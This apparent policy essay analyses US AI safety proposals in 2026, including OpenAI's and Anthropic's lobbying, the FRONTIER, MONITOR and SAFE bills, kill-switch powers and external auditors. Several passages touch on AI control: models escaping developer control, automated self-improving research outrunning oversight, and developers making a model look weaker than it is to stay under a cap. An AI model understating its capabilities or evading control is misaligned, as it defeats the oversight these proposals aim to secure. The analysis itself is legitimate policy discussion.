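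Writing a company's existing practice into law still has some value. No law stopped OpenAI from loosening its Preparedness Framework in 2025, and a federal law could have. The law would also bind Meta and xAI, which have promised less in some areas. But none of the duties OpenAI requested would force it to delay a model it wanted to release. The June blueprint, to which Lehane referred readers for details, would give CAISI no power to block a release.

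A week later twenty advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked Senate leaders for more in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. They wanted "the government, not AI companies," to set binding safety standards, along with mandatory independent audits and a federal law that left the states free to go further. Alex Bores and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had supported SB 1047, also signed. The letter differed from Lehane's post mainly over who would write the standards. Lehane wanted "democratically accountable" ones, but he also planned for the developers to start at once on voluntary standards of their own, "with or without government support".

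### Self-improvement and the red line

Lehane used his strongest language about recursive self-improvement. He wrote that the fully autonomous kind wasn't happening yet and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely."

Lehane's sentence is closer to a red line than OpenAI's 2023 proposal, which described even trying to stop superintelligence as risky. But a prohibition needs someone outside the company to decide when the banned activity becomes acceptable, and a penalty for going ahead too soon. The sentence provides for neither, and it is unclear whether "we" meant OpenAI or the whole industry.

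The words "fully autonomous" also leave a lot out. OpenAI says it aims to build automated AI researchers that work under human supervision. If such researchers designed a new model, ran all the experiments and wrote the training code, and one person approved the final training run, the work might count as supervised even if that person understood very little of what they approved. Lehane gave no test for telling real supervision from formal approval.

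He did ask governments to set "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, and wrote that OpenAI should slow down if it couldn't otherwise meet certain bars. Such a bar would be a binding rule if a government could order a company to stop when it reached that bar, but Lehane didn't say whether governments could do so.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for violators. Stan (2026) describes the bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Like Lehane, Khanna would allow self-improvement once it was safe, but his bill would let the federal government decide when the ban ended. OpenAI doesn't appear to have taken a public position on the bill, though it could reasonably object if the ban also covered the supervised research it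 is already doing.

California also moved toward binding rules. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement and order an emergency shutdown, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). They would also require independent testing throughout a model's training. Two years earlier Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which was less demanding in several of these respects. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, promised to act on the recommendations quickly.

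Altman and Brockman returned to the subject on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", which sounds more like a cap on capability than anything in Lehane's post. In the same opening passage, they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The two positions are consistent if the cap is far above today's models. But Altman and Brockman presented the limits as a starting point for shared standards, which bind nobody until a government or a contract makes them compulsory.

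### New York in September

Lehane had also promised to push for compatible international rules, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* that on 21 September, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, OpenAI called on the US to lead a coalition that would coordinate AI standards. The next day, President Trump said that the US "rejects" global regulation of AI. On 23 September, Altman and Amodei appeared at the UN Security Council.

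The Security Council is one of the few international bodies that can create duties for every country. In 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to pass and enforce laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could in principle require every country to regulate frontier AI. But after Trump's remark an American veto was close to certain, so appearing before the Council exposed neither company to any new rule.

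Both companies may also have lost some of the administration's goodwill, which they depend on, by going to the UN the day after the president ruled out global regulation. In June, the administration had cut off foreign customers' access to two of Anthropic's models. The companies could have sought a good reputation in a less risky way, which suggests that reputation was not their only motive.

OpenAI's coalition was easier to reconcile with Trump's position than a treaty would have been, because countries can coordinate technical standards without regulating anyone. That was also its weakness, and the weakness of the forum Altman had proposed in July. The US government was meanwhile making tentative approaches to China about AI, including a possible hotline for avoiding conflict, but a hotline would not limit what either country built.

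Altman had meanwhile narrowed what he meant by slowing down. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing AI doesn't mean stopping innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models in the week after their calls to slow down.

The releases are weak evidence of hypocrisy, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked for a slowdown that applied to everyone. Companies decide to train a model months before releasing it, and a company that held back a finished model on its own would mostly help its competitors. But each release gives rivals a reason to hurry theirs, and neither company offered even a short delay that others might have matched.

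### Four bills that could stop a release

Congress had many AI bills before it by then but had voted on few. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. In July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. According to Politico, it would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to shut down or slow dangerous models, and would require developers to build the technical means to do so.

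Senate majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were also negotiating a bill, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

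In 2025 Cruz wrote the Senate version of the moratorium on state AI laws and prompted Altman to call prior approval "disastrous". A year later he was negotiating a power to block releases, although he still wanted to override the states. When Reuters reported the talks, the negotiators had published no text and hadn't agreed who would run the safety tests or how much power the government would have.

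In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier bills, not including the Senate draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Congress had repeatedly tried to block state AI laws over the previous two years, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford call the change "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

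The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three bills. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, seven weeks after their Great American AI Act draft, and *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as the frontier-safety core of that draft. The July version set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders when a catastrophe was imminent, according to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). State attorneys general who opted in could also enforce the fines. Hashim and colleagues consider Trahan's revised version the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

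Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would restrict releases the most. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it a licensing law. The government already has some influence over releases in practice. In the summer, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners that officials had vetted, and Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise the administration's present approach. In September, Schiff (2026) had already written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he was "glad that the biggest AI companies are clamoring for regulation" and wanted a law to put independent monitors inside all of them.

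MONITOR is also the closest of the bills to the licensing agency that Altman recommended to senators in May 2023, so it is the one for developers to support if they still want the licences they asked for that year.

Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, wrote the SAFE AI Act. They released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Under the bill, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs described the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

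The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could presumably have sought damages from OpenAI for the July break-in without having to prove much about OpenAI's intentions.

| Proposal | Power to block a model | Who would test it | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Yes, subject to challenge in court | Not agreed | Overridden |
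| Revised FRONTIER Act | Yes | Independent verification organisations | Stronger laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, by refusing approval | Independent verification organisations | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Yes, and emergency orders to halt | Government evaluators inside the companies | Stronger laws survive |
| Anthropic's draft | Only for imminent catastrophic risk | Registered evaluators whom the developers may pay | Some overridden |

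The choice between private and government testers could matter as much as the power to block. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verifiers, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI moves too fast for fixed rules. He prefers a competitive market of verifiers whom the government can hold accountable for results. The analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology who marked up OpenAI's June blueprint, which also relies on private assessors, saw government testers as a simpler option. With only about five frontier developers to test, they might be quicker to set up and more independent. But they would need salaries competitive with the developers', and Congress would have to fund them every year.

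### Limits on growth

SAFE is the first of these bills to address the pace of development directly. It would let CAISI require a company to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders had suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast the frontier advanced each year, and SAFE is the first bill to take up that idea.

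Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, but they would slow progress less than they seem to. If CAISI let each developer double its training compute every year, better methods would turn that doubling into a 6.3-fold increase in effective compute, at the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues cited (about 3.2-fold a year). Without the cap, a developer that quadrupled its compute would get a nearly 13-fold increase, so the cap would only halve the increase. Automated research would weaken the cap further, because it speeds up improvements in methods, which the cap doesn't limit.

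The bill's sponsors could answer that CAISI may also limit capabilities directly. But there is no agreed way to measure capability on a single scale, and a company near its limit would have good reason to make a model look weaker than it is.

Hashim and colleagues consider timing the draft's biggest weakness. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, companies wouldn't face the main duties until July 2028.

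A hypothetical example shows why that could be too late if research does become automatic. Suppose the next generation of models takes a year to build, and each generation halves the time needed for the one after it. New generations would arrive after 12, 18, 21 and 22.5 months, and all later ones before month 24. If rules took effect in month 18, all the generations that followed would arrive within six months. The halving is invented, and real progress would run into limits that the example leaves out, such as the supply of chips and experiments that take weeks however clever the researcher is. Even so, a delay that would be normal for a law on food labelling is a serious risk here.

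### What the developers have said

None of the five main developers appears to have endorsed or opposed the Senate draft, the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act or the SAFE draft by name. The lack of a position on the last two means little, since Schiff and the SAFE sponsors had only just published them. The FRONTIER Act, however, has been public in some form since July.

OpenAI came closest to a general commitment. Lehane wrote in September that "several serious frontier safety proposals" were taking shape and that the company expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". Each of the four proposals would do that, so OpenAI could keep its word by supporting any of them or by waiting for one it liked better. Lehane did not mention preemption, which the June blueprint had called for. He wrote that states should keep acting until Congress did, and that agreeing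 on common rules "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

In October, Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill, which the company had been showing to members of Congress in confidence. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed it and said it represented proposals the company had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This is one of the few cases in which outsiders can compare a developer's private lobbying with its public position.

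The draft broadly matches Amodei's June proposal. It would let the government block dangerous models, a power that OpenAI's blueprint had withheld. But the draft is narrower than what Amodei proposed. The government could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. In June Amodei had also named a fourth danger, automated research that could speed up the other three, which isn't among the grounds for blocking a model that Bot Mutiny lists.

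Much would depend on the word "imminent". If a model had a 1% chance, over the next ten years, of helping someone kill 10,000 people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths, twice the draft's threshold. But officials could hardly call the attack imminent if no attacker had started planning it. Most biological risks look like this until very late, and by then anyone who wanted a copy of an open model would have it.

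The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Developers could pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that wants its contract renewed may still hesitate to report a bad result.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it read as if the company had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. He argued that the bill might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June without any detailed statute, but a court might read a narrow new law as the limit of the government's power.

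The criticism is a little harsh. A developer that has suffered an abrupt government order understandably wants clear conditions, and Amodei had publicly asked for protection against arbitrary decisions. Senators may also find a narrow power easier to vote for. But a company that wanted the strongest law it could get would normally ask for more than it expected and let others narrow it. By drafting the compromise itself, Anthropic gave opponents of the FRONTIER Act a weaker alternative backed by a safety-minded company.

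Google, Microsoft and Meta don't appear to have taken a public position on any of these bills, and their earlier statements only hint at their views. Hassabis wanted to start with a voluntary stage but eventually require every frontier model to pass a standards body's tests, which is similar to MONITOR. Microsoft asked for a licensing agency in 2023 but has since become wary of prior approval, and Zuckerberg complained in July about controlling AI tightly.

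None of the five developers would lose much by waiting a little before endorsing a bill. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will expire, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then control Congress, which makes a strict bill more likely to get a hearing, but not more likely to get Trump's signature. Endorsing a bill would also be riskier for a developer in spring 2027 than in December.

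### Auditors by 31 December

Before Congress acted, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced in October, told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, Hashim and colleagues report. That deadline is a year before audits begin under Illinois law. No act of Congress requires the audits, so the penalty for missing the deadline is unclear. But the June order against Anthropic's models showed that the administration has other ways to make a developer cooperate.

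OpenAI and Anthropic should have little difficulty agreeing, since Altman had publicly backed independent auditors in September and Anthropic had already committed to embedded evaluators. Google, Meta and Microsoft don't seem to have responded publicly. The harder problem may be finding auditors, because few organisations can do the work and California has only begun to set up a way to certify them. A company in a hurry will probably choose a firm it already knows.

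Auditors also depend on employees who will talk to them. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 9 October for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, and it says the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator. If their account is right, requiring companies to hire auditors will achieve little unless the law also protects employees who talk to them.
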